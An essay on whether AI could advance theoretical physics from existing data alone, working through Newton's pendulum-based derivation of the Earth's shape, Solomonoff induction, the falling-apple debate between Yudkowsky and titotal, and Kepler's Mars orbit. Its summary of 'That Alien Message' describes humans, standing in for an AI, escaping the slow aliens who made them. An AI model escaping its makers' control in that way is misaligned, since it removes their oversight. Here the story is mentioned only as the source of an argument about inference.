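# Could AI advance theoretical physics without new experiments?

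## What theoretical physics needs from observation

Theoretical physics uses mathematical models to explain and predict natural phenomena, and experimental physics measures those phenomena. Theorists' predictions give experimenters something to look for, and theorists revisit their equations when a measurement is unexpected.

AI systems may come to do much of the work of theoretical physics, faster and in greater volume than people can, but this work would not produce new measurements. Some writers think that would matter little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, claimed in a passage quoted by the blogger titotal that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Others expect that the pace of experiments would soon limit progress in physics.

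The disagreement bears on a larger one about an *intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI ability driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the governance research group GovAI, describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further, predicting that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of science and technology into years or months. Physics offers a natural objection to that further step. Copying AI researchers in a data centre doesn't make a particle accelerator run faster, so if progress needs new measurements, the extra thinking would have to wait for them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly have both argued along these lines.

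The time experiments take can also limit how sharply growth accelerates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot approach a vertical asymptote unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If each cycle required an experiment that took years, the cycle could not become shorter than that. AI research may not need such experiments, but experts still disagree about whether automating it would bring a rapid acceleration, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop in July 2025.

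### How a theorist works

A theorist builds theories, picks questions for them to answer, turns those questions into calculations and compares the results with measurements. Isaac Newton took all of these steps when a pendulum prompted him to study the shape of the Earth.

For small swings, a pendulum takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to go out and back, where L is its length and g is the local strength of gravity, so it swings more slowly where gravity is weaker. In the early 1670s the French astronomer Jean Richer set up a pendulum clock in Cayenne, French Guiana, about five degrees from the equator. He had calibrated the clock to Paris time, but in Cayenne it lost around 2.5 minutes a day. *How Newton Derived the Shape of Earth* (2022), an article by Miguel Ohnesorge for the American Physical Society, reconstructs how Newton interpreted this.

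Newton already had a theory that every particle of matter attracts every other. He asked what shape a spinning planet would settle into if it behaved like a fluid. To calculate this, he imagined two channels of water meeting at the Earth's centre, one running to a pole and the other to the equator. In equilibrium the two columns must weigh the same. Rotation lightens the equatorial column, so it must be longer, and the planet bulges at the equator.

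Newton got his numbers from a trial case, a planet whose polar and equatorial axes are in the ratio 100 to 101. He calculated that, without rotation, gravity at its pole would exceed gravity at its equator in the ratio 501 to 500. Multiplying each figure by the length of the column from the planet's centre to that point gives the ratio of the columns' weights, 501 to 505. For the columns to balance, rotation has to cancel 4 parts in 505 of the equatorial column's weight. On the real Earth, rotation cancels only about 1 part in 290. Scaling the bulge down in proportion gives axes of 689 to 692, a flattening of about 1 in 230.

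Newton used this shape to calculate how gravity changes with latitude. He predicted that a pendulum keeping time in Paris would need shortening by 0.089 inches to keep time in Cayenne. The measured figure was 0.125 inches. For Gorée, an island off Senegal, he predicted 0.081 inches, and the measured figure was 0.100 inches.

### Four jobs that observation does

Observation records what nature does, while an experiment arranges conditions to isolate one cause. Richer's work is a borderline case. Newton's comparison of gold with wood is clearly an experiment. He hung equal weights of different materials as pendulums of equal length and watched whether they swung together. MathPages' *Gravitational and Inertial Mass in Newton's Principia* gives the rule that, for pendulums of equal length, mass is proportional to weight times the square of the swing time. So equal weights that swing together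 have equal masses. The pendulums did swing together, and Newton wrote, in a passage Bob Sciamanda posted to a physics mailing list, that he could have detected a difference in mass of less than a thousandth.

Observation and experiment supply *empirical feedback*, meaning results from the world that suggest, correct or refute a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists many roles for such results and notes that one experiment may play several at once. Four roles matter most for what AI could do alone, and results from pendulums have played all four.

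Richer's slow clock posed a problem only because clocks had recently become accurate enough to reveal the effect. According to the Académie des sciences, Christiaan Huygens had built the first mechanical precision clock, with an error below one second per hour. Richer's clock lost about six seconds per hour, which on a much less accurate clock would have been indistinguishable from ordinary error.

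The size and direction of the loss then helped to suggest a hypothesis. Losing 2.5 minutes a day means running 0.17 per cent slow, and because g varies as the inverse square of the swing time, gravity in Cayenne had to be about 0.35 per cent weaker than in Paris. Huygens's theory of centrifugal motion offered a cause, since the Earth's rotation offsets gravity most strongly at the equator. But on a perfectly round Earth this effect makes a difference of only about 0.19 per cent between the two places. Something else had to contribute, and a bulge would do it. (Newton had another reason for wanting a bulge: on a round, solid Earth the oceans would pile up at the equator, which he thought absurd.)

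Measurement also determines constants that theory leaves free. The pendulum formula holds for any value of g. To learn that g is about 9.81 metres per second squared in Paris, someone has to time a pendulum there and measure its length. Newton needed that number for his calculation, along with the size of the Earth, which he took from surveys in England and France.

Finally, observation decides between rival theories. Newton's figure for the flattening of the Earth depends on the Earth's particles attracting one another. Huygens did not accept that they do, and he calculated a smaller flattening of about 1 in 578. The APS article, following the historian George Smith, describes Newton's predictions about the Earth's shape and gravity as the only test in the *Principia* (1687) of whether gravity acts between all particles of matter.

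When the last edition of the *Principia* came out, Newton had one survey of how the length of a degree changes with latitude, and it implied that the Earth was stretched at the poles, not flattened as he had predicted. Of the five pendulum measurements he had, only Richer's came near his prediction. By 1909 the major measurements had converged on a flattening of 1 in 297.6, give or take 0.9, and in 1926 the astronomer Samuel Oppenheim judged the evidence for Newtonian gravity on Earth overwhelming. Confirmation had taken more than two centuries, compared with about a year for Newton's first derivation, though theorists spent part of those centuries improving their models of the Earth's interior rather than waiting for data.

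A good theorist can sometimes find problems and hypotheses without observations. Newton's theory would have raised the question of spinning planets even without Richer's pendulum measurements in Cayenne. But observations were needed to determine the value of g and whether Newton or Huygens was right.

### The main theories

In *Newtonian gravity*, the theory Newton was testing, two masses attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², which grows with each mass and drops to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists have to measure the constant G.

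*General relativity*, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, replaces the force of gravity with geometry. Mass and energy curve space and time, and freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths through them. Where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light, the theory's predictions nearly match Newton's. But it explains the gold and the wood better, because a path through curved space and time is the same whatever travels along it. In Newton's theory, the exact match between weight and mass is a coincidence.

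*Quantum mechanics*, which dates from the 1920s, describes matter and light at the scale of atoms. It gives probabilities for the outcomes of measurements, and it allows many quantities to change only in steps. Even a clock pendulum's energy changes in steps, but each step is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴ joules, far too small to notice.

The *Standard Model* is the quantum theory of the known elementary particles and three of the forces between them: electromagnetism, the strong force that binds atomic nuclei, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. It describes the particles in a pendulum and the forces that hold them together, but it leaves out gravity, so it cannot explain why the pendulum swings. It also contains about nineteen constants that physicists have to measure, or more if neutrino masses are counted.

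### Underdetermination

Timing an ordinary pendulum with an ordinary clock gives results equally compatible with Newton's and Einstein's theories. Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* for cases like this, where several theories fit the available data equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with shopping. If a person spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, they did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Adding a point rules out infinitely many of them, but infinitely many remain.

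Underdetermination also makes it hard to know why a prediction failed. Newton's figure for Cayenne was too small. The error could have been in the law of gravity, in Richer's measurement or in the assumption that the Earth is equally dense throughout. Newton suspected the assumption about density, and later work supported him. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced a similar choice when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's law, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist, and only general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could not tell from the anomalies alone whether each required a new planet or a new theory.

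Some underdetermination lasts only until a better measurement is made, but some is permanent. Newton's mechanics gives identical predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so no observation could tell the two apart.

Philosophers disagree about how far the problem reaches. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, John Norton (2003) rejects the thesis that evidence always underdetermines theory, calling it little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction. He has a point, because a wild curve through ten points isn't as credible as a straight line just because both pass through the points. A better reasoner could therefore learn more from the same data. But John Stuart Mill thought there were probably a thousand more hypotheses, as possible as the ones people discuss, that human minds are "unfitted to conceive". A more capable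 theorist would think of more of them, and would then have more rivals to rule out.

### Four meanings of "without experiment"

The claim that AI could advance physics without experiment changes a good deal with what the AI has to work with:

- no data at all, only logic and mathematics;
- existing data only, meaning everything that people have already measured and recorded, whether or not anyone has fully analysed it;
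- existing data plus simulation, meaning computer calculations of how a system behaves if stated laws and starting conditions hold;
- new experiments, but far fewer of them.

A machine with no data at all could not have worked out the shape of the Earth. That shape depends partly on how fast the Earth spins, which mathematics alone cannot determine because it is equally consistent with planets that spin quickly or slowly.

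It is quite plausible that AI could advance theoretical physics using only existing data, since Newton did something close to this. He worked out the Earth's shape using pendulum figures that were more than a decade old and other people's surveys. He correctly concluded that the Earth is flattened at the poles, though his value for the flattening was about 30 per cent larger than the modern satellite value of 1 in 298. However, existing data have gaps that no analysis can fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the search for neutral currents, a form of the weak force. One team had designed its detector to record only events that produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Neutral currents don't produce muons, so if the team had kept that design, nobody could have found neutral currents in its records.

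Simulation would have helped Newton with the density problem. He could have calculated thousands of model Earths, each with a different interior, and discarded those inconsistent with Richer's clock readings. He would still have needed more measurements to choose among the several that remained. The simulations also could not have tested the law of gravity, because the law is one of their inputs.

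The most promising interpretation of "without new experiments" is "with far fewer", because a machine that reasons well could use theory to work out where a measurement is worth making. In Newton's calculation, gravity increases from the equator to the pole with the square of the sine of the latitude, so stations near the equator and the Arctic reveal the most about the Earth's shape, while two at similar latitudes reveal very little. French surveyors had measured arcs in France for decades and wrongly concluded that the Earth was elongated at the poles. In the 1730s, Pierre Louis Moreau de Maupertuis led an expedition to Lapland, measured a single arc near the Arctic Circle and found that the Earth was flattened at the poles. Better reasoning might have sent him there sooner, but the measurement would still have been necessary.

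## Formal arguments about how much can be inferred from little data

A better reasoner than the French surveyors might have needed fewer measurements. Probability theory helps us work out how many fewer, because it sets a limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Yudkowsky bases his claim about the falling apple on an argument that this limit is far above what people have achieved.

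### That Alien Message

The claim comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that includes an argument. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars begin to change at a rate of one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read the changes as binary digits. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell. The stars then stop changing for ten years.

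Two theories remain when the second grid arrives. One holds that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other that it encodes a cellular automaton, which is an array of cells that change by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough for physicists to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid contains information about acceleration, and they have to revise their equations heavily, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The grids are frames of a video, sent by slow and not very intelligent aliens who are running humanity as a simulation. Once the aliens start talking to them, the humans take half a billion years to escape, which is three days for the aliens. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent its makers.

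Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his senses efficiently. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", which gives every hypothesis a probability and updates those probabilities correctly on evidence. He argues that by the third video frame, this machine would be directly considering general relativity, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". It might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

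He accepts that there are limits. One is that an extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining *probability mass*, meaning the total probability of the hypotheses still in play. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty. Hypotheses with a combined probability p predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p of the mass, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. A surprising bit can eliminate much more, but this rarely happens.

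If each bit of data rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, picking one out of a billion equally probable hypotheses takes about 30 bits. A webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains over seven million bits. If every bit were that informative, three frames would be far more than enough to identify a theory that takes a few thousand bits to write down.

But Yudkowsky names two more limits. The first is that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. The second, which matters most for the apple, is that a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the possible worlds.

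### Solomonoff induction

As the ideal against which to measure human reasoning, Yudkowsky uses *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and it works as follows:

1. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program given enough time and memory, and treat each program as a hypothesis about what produced the string.
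3. Give a program that is L bits long a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the observations.
5. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight of the surviving programs that output a 1 next with the total weight of those that output a 0.

Suppose the observations are 0101010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 12 bits, and one that prints these ten digits followed by endless 1s might take 20. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight. Counting only these two programs, the odds are 256 to 1 that the next digit is 0. For hypotheses that give only probabilities, the method multiplies each one's weight by the probability it assigned to the data.

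Mathematicians can prove that the method predicts well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives a bound for any weighted mixture of hypotheses. If one hypothesis has weight w, the mixture gives any data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them, because the hypothesis is one term in the sum. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total penalty for bad predictions exceeds the hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w bits. A theory 16,000 bits long has weight 2^−16,000, so the excess is at most 16,000 bits, however long the observations continue. Solomonoff proved a related result in 1978, that the method's total prediction error is bounded for any computable source, which *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) restates. If the laws of physics are short, an ideal reasoner could therefore in principle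 learn to predict with them after fairly few mistakes.

The guarantee covers predictions of the next observation but doesn't identify the laws behind them. Two theories that predict the same pixels satisfy it equally well, and the method never has to choose between them. The guarantee also assumes that nature is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider this a mild assumption because the computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg calls it "a stance that is hard to evaluate".

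No machine can carry out the method, because step 4 can't be finished. Some programs run forever without producing another digit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can approximate the weights by limiting its search time, and the approximation approaches the true values as the time limit grows (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*).

However, any such approximation loses the guarantee, as Sterkenburg shows with a simplified version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than a half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So every predictor that anyone can build fails on some computable patterns and needs restrictive assumptions to succeed on others. Sterkenburg concludes that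 advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

Solomonoff induction therefore shows how much the data could support, but it gives no reason to expect that a physical machine would get close to that limit. Yudkowsky says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory information efficiently.

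### What a webcam cannot detect

titotal, a computational physicist, replied to the story in 2023. The reply takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the machine's list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but it is a natural way to read him. titotal grants that the laws are short and that a superintelligence could handle the mathematics. Two frames might even be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions, if the apple turned slightly between them. The objection is that the footage lacks the information needed to get from there to gravity.

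Two apples that fall side by side attract each other so weakly that they do not visibly move closer together. An observer who has never heard of the Earth sees only that they accelerate downwards together, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. titotal calculated the attraction for two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, but some of the figures are wrong because the post doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass to get the acceleration. The table gives corrected values for two apples in empty space.

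| Quantity | titotal | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 1 ångström | 13 ångströms |
| Time until they collide | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The corrected movement is thirteen times larger, but still only about a millionth of a millimetre. Titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between two apples. Filming more apples wouldn't necessarily average out the wind's effect, because neighbouring apples alter the airflow around each other and the air may itself push them together.

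In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed apparatus built for the purpose. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, and placed lead balls of about 160 kg near the small ones. The attraction twisted the wire, and an enclosure kept draughts from disturbing it. At the same distance, a ball of that mass pulls 1,600 times as hard as one of titotal's apples. As titotal says, nobody carries out an experiment like this by accident, so a large archive of ordinary video would be a poor substitute.

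Without such an experiment, many explanations of the falling apple remain possible. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might have an unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them downwards. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. If masses attract, the force might fall off with the cube of the distance, or with its logarithm. titotal adds that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts against Newton's explanation because it requires an off-screen body some 10²⁵ times more massive than anything in view.

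That last argument is weak. Solomonoff's method penalises programs for their length, not for the size of the world they describe, and writing a number as large as 10²⁵ takes only about 83 bits. The spaceship is also an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from the similarity between gravity and acceleration.

titotal then revealed that both pictures in the post were computer-generated. The apple came from an animation and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and neither used Newtonian gravity or general relativity. Real footage might contain more physical detail than these pictures did. But a machine that knows only the pixels cannot assume that its footage is real, so it has to leave some probability for worlds in which neither theory holds.

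### Three frames of a falling apple

A worked example shows how little the footage could help distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second, each pixel covers 1 mm, and an apple starts from rest in the first frame. The apple has fallen 5.4 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third, so it falls 16.4 mm in the second interval. That is about 1.1 cm more than in the first interval, and the difference equals g multiplied by the square of the time between frames.

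Rounded to whole pixels, the apple's positions are 0, 5 and 22 mm. It moves 5 mm between the first two frames and 17 mm between the next two. The difference of 12 mm gives a value for g of 10.8 metres per second squared, about 10 per cent too high. This is a decent measurement from a tenth of a second of video, provided that the machine already has the frame rate and the scale of the picture. Without them, it can only calculate an acceleration of 12 pixels per frame per frame. It would also need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant, because a constant acceleration fits any three positions.

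At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of order GM/rc², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where M and r are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. For the 1.1 cm difference, this correction shifts the apple by roughly 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom and about a hundred million times smaller than a pixel. The machine could not detect even this shift as a discrepancy, because it has no independent value of g and would simply measure a very slightly different one.

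Under Bayes's rule, the odds between two theories after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the data are under one theory than under the other. Here the ratio is almost exactly 1. Even if the machine were given g to ten digits in advance, and rounding to the nearest pixel were the only source of error, three frames would supply on average about 10⁻¹⁶ bits of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, so doubling them would take nearly forty million years of continuous video.

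The frames also can't distinguish Newton's inverse-square law from the cruder hypothesis of a constant force. Gravity weakens with height by about three parts in ten million per metre, so the difference over a fall of two centimetres is too small to detect. The frames support "things accelerate downwards", and anything more specific has to come from the prior.

### Whether general relativity is the simpler theory

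Newton's theory looks much simpler than general relativity, with one short formula instead of ten linked equations. Some defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that this impression comes from the order in which people learn physics. Newton's formula assumes flat space, universal time and a force that acts instantly at any distance, and a complete program would have to specify all of these. Einstein's equation is also short in the language of geometry: Gμν = (8πG/c⁴)Tμν, with the curvature of spacetime on the left and matter and energy on the right.

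The defenders' case is much stronger if the reasoner already knows special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, in which no signal travels faster than light. Newton's gravity acts instantaneously, which conflicts with this limit, so it has to be replaced, and general relativity is a natural candidate. But the frames don't contain the evidence for special relativity. Light crosses a three-metre room in about ten nanoseconds, and the interval between frames is over three million times longer. A machine that has seen only the apple would not improve any of its predictions by adding the speed of light as a constant.

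titotal offers a different argument for the simpler theory, which is that anyone programming a simulation of a falling apple would consider general relativity a waste of computing power. That may be true, but it concerns running time, and Solomonoff's prior depends only on length. Under that prior, a short program that needs a billion years to produce one frame keeps its full weight. A prior that penalised slow programs would favour a constant downward acceleration over both Newton and Einstein.

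A deeper difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching computers changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters with unlimited data, but with three frames it can decide the question. If a language with built-in tools for curved spaces shortened general relativity by 1,000 bits relative to Newton's theory, the prior odds would change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and 10⁻¹⁶ bits of evidence would not correct them. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of the method assign to a given sequence "can be literally anything". The machine therefore cannot use Solomonoff induction to choose between the theories until someone has chosen a language, and nothing in the method determines which language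 to use.

### Considering a theory and believing it

Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would be considering general relativity. This is trivially true for Solomonoff's method, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives, including general relativity and infinitely many wrong theories. A machine using it would therefore be considering general relativity even if it never saw the apple.

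A physical machine can examine only a limited number of hypotheses, so a hypothesis "under direct consideration" has to be on a fairly short list. A machine that searched in order of length would not get as far as general relativity. If the theory took 1,000 bits to state, around 10³⁰¹ other programs would be at least as short. The machine would need some other reason to examine theories like general relativity early in its search.

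Mathematics could supply a hypothesis. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein used it. A superintelligence that had explored mathematics widely might well try curved spacetime early on. But then the hypothesis would come from the mathematics, and three frames of almost any moving object would have worked as well as three frames of the falling apple.

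titotal considers this reading and dismisses it, on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the right equations. This is too quick. A monkey could not work out what follows from the equations, whereas a machine with general relativity on its list could calculate that Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun would test it. That would be a real advance over a machine that had never thought of the theory, though it would still need someone to point a telescope at Mercury.

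### From laws to pixels

To predict the webcam's pixels, a hypothesis needs a law of gravity and also a description of the apple, the lighting, the camera and the way the camera encodes its picture. Some critics argue that these *bridge rules*, which link the laws to the observations, would take up many more bits than the laws. A machine that minimised the total length of the laws and bridge rules might then select clumsy laws with simple bridge rules.

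Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives rough numbers that count against this. He treats a theory as two programs, one that generates a universe and one that extracts what a particular observer in it, such as a video camera, records. He estimates that the Standard Model plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and conjectures that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Locating the observer takes about 111 bits, less than a hundredth of even the shorter estimate for the laws. This total includes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from eight planets and 33 to pick out one of seven billion people.

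However, Hutter leaves random events and the observer's limited perception out of this count. A program that starts at the Big Bang would also have to specify the random quantum events that led to this particular apple and camera. Nobody knows how many bits that would take, and it could easily be more than the laws take. The critics may be right about these extra bits, but Newton's theory and Einstein's need nearly the same bridge rules, so the extra bits mostly cancel when the machine compares the two.

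It does matter when the machine compares either theory with a shallow description, such as "draw this apple, then move it down 5 pixels, then 17". For theories that get some observations wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections to the length of the theory. On this measure, a deep theory scores better only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length. Two small movements take perhaps ten or twenty bits to write down, so predicting them could not justify a theory of 16,000 bits. The theory would have to shorten the description of the picture by explaining why apples look as they do.

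More data would change the result, because the laws need stating only once and the savings grow with every new observation. Hutter similarly compares models of the solar system. A Sun-centred model needs an extra calculation to recover what people see from the Earth, so it is better only if it saves more bits elsewhere than that calculation adds. By 1600 astronomers had tables full of planetary positions, and Hutter judges the Sun-centred model clearly superior on that evidence.

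### Limits on computing time

Even when the data determine an answer, finding it may take too long. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, contrasts two puzzles. If someone with three siblings says that the first is male and the second is female, no intelligence could deduce the sex of the third, because the information is missing. A map fully determines the shortest route through a list of cities, but checking every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe will last. The post argues that even if three frames did contain enough information to discover gravity, a machine that began with no knowledge would have to build up the necessary ideas one after another, which takes time.

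Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) proved a related result about physics in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*. They considered an experimenter who has complete snapshots of how a system has changed at several moments and wants to know which equations of motion could have produced them. The difficulty is like having two photographs of a spinning wheel, which may have made any number of full turns between them. A complicated system behaves like many such wheels at once, and only certain combinations of turns correspond to physically possible equations. Finding such a combination is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method that always worked would also solve a large class of problems, including a version of the route puzzle, that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, however much data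 the experimenter collects.

These results concern the hardest cases, so they are weaker than they sound. Real problems often have structure that makes them easier. For example, computer scientists have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 points. Cubitt and colleagues also present an algorithm that works for systems with only a few independently changing parts. They note that other theoretical considerations might simplify fundamental theories in ways their hardness result doesn't assume. General relativity may be one of the easier cases, since a person found it.

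But he did not start from nothing. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that intelligent systems avoid impossible searches by reusing stored ideas, and that any helpful assumptions built into a machine are also knowledge that came from somewhere. On this view, a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is close to a contradiction. One commenter objected that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned from the rules alone to play chess and Go better than any human. But AlphaZero could use the exact rules to generate as many practice games as it needed, while a machine trying to discover physics does not yet know the rules. Another commenter noted that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so a learner may not need much initial knowledge.

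### Replacing three frames with the scientific literature

An AI that does physics will have far more information than a webcam provides, and titotal accepts that no real system would be as restricted as the one in the thought experiment. Even in *That Alien Message*, the humans have gaps in their physics of the aliens' world after millennia of studying the frames. They later get access to the aliens' internet, read a handful of physics papers, and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had, so their success depends partly on experiments they didn't do themselves.

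The scientific literature contains far stronger evidence for general relativity than the three frames do. General relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century (titotal gives 38, an older estimate). Even if astronomers' measurements were uncertain by as much as 2 arcseconds, with normally distributed errors, this one number would supply over 300 bits of evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's with no undiscovered planets, compared with about 10⁻¹⁶ bits from the three frames.

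The literature also helps with the other difficulties. It contains the evidence for special relativity, which makes general relativity a natural next step. Papers describe their instruments, units and likely errors, so the machine doesn't have to infer the bridge rules from pixels. Existing mathematics and physics also spare it much of the searching. A very capable reasoner with everything published by 1914 could quite plausibly have reached general relativity without a new measurement, since Einstein came close to doing that. None of the theorems settles whether existing AI systems could do the same, so those systems would have to be tested.

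The calculation for the apple may also apply to theories that nobody has found yet. If the predictions of two candidate theories differ by much less than the measurement error for every recorded measurement, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A machine that has read everything could then choose between them only by its prior, which depends on the language chosen to describe the theories. It could still calculate which new measurement would distinguish them and how precise that measurement would have to be.

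## Cases in which observation led and theory followed

Physicists have often measured something before they had a theory that could explain it. They needed the data, but a better theorist might not have. If everything people already knew was compatible with a different result, reasoning could not have replaced the measurement. Otherwise, a better theorist could have worked out the result in advance, and the data only prompted people to look.

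### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

Until the early seventeenth century, European astronomers built planetary orbits out of circles. Johannes Kepler gave up the circle after studying the records of Tycho Brahe, who had spent decades measuring the planets' positions without a telescope. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* (Boccaletti, 2001) retraces how Kepler did this.

Kepler began work on Mars in 1600. He first assumed that it moves on a circle, with the Sun off centre, and that its motion would look uniform from another off-centre point called the *equant*. To place the Sun, the centre and the equant, he needed four observations of Mars at *opposition*, when the Earth lies directly between Mars and the Sun. Mars then appears in the same direction from the Earth as it would from the Sun. Kepler chose the oppositions of 1587, 1591, 1593 and 1595, and went through the calculation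 at least seventy times. His model then gave the direction of Mars to within 2.2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), which was about as accurate as the observations themselves.

But the model got the distance to Mars wrong. It put the centre of the orbit 0.61 of the way from the Sun to the equant, while triangulating between the Sun, the Earth and Mars placed it about halfway. When Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, the directions were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, roughly a quarter of the Moon's width. Ptolemy, whose astronomy had dominated for over a thousand years, had claimed an accuracy of only about 10 arcminutes, so he could not have noticed an error that small. Tycho's data were accurate to 2 arcminutes, according to *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020). Kepler decided the model was wrong, and later wrote that those eight minutes alone had led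 the way to a reformed astronomy.

Kepler next tried egg-shaped orbits. The true orbit was narrower than the circle by about 0.43 per cent of the radius on each side. In a passage translated in *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011), he recalls coming "perhaps by chance" upon the secant of 5°18′, the largest angle at Mars between the Sun and the centre of the orbit. That secant is 1.0043, which exceeds 1 by the same 0.43 per cent. The coincidence led him to a rule for the distance between Mars and the Sun, r = a(1 + e cos E), where a is the radius of the circle, e is the Sun's distance from the centre as a fraction of that radius, and E is an angle measured around the circle from the point farthest from the Sun. Combined with his law of the planet's speed, this rule describes an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

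Tycho's observations refuted one hypothesis, suggested another and determined the constants of Mars's orbit. Reasoning could not have supplied the constants, because planets can have nearly circular orbits or very elongated ones. It might have supplied the ellipse, since a reasoner who had thought of an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance could have derived that shape before looking at Mars. But other laws of attraction give other shapes, so the reasoner would have needed the data to choose among the laws.

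Almost all of the observations Kepler used existed before he started, so a faster reasoner could have saved most of the nine years he took to publish. It could not have shortened the years Tycho spent observing, because Mars comes to opposition only about every 780 days, and four oppositions in a row span more than six years.

Kepler may also have been lucky in how precise the data were. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) points out that they were precise enough to rule out a circle but too coarse to show the small disturbances caused by other planets, which would have misled him. A better theorist could fit a simple orbit first and then look for a cause of the remaining errors, and so would depend less on such luck.

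### Planck and the infrared measurements

The radiation inside a closed oven, called *black-body radiation*, has a spectrum that depends only on the oven's temperature. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for the spectrum that worked well at short wavelengths. By 1900 two teams in Berlin had measured the spectrum at much longer wavelengths. One team, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum, covered wavelengths of 30 to 60 micrometres and temperatures of 200 to 1,500 °C, according to *The invention of the quantum energy concept according to Planck*.

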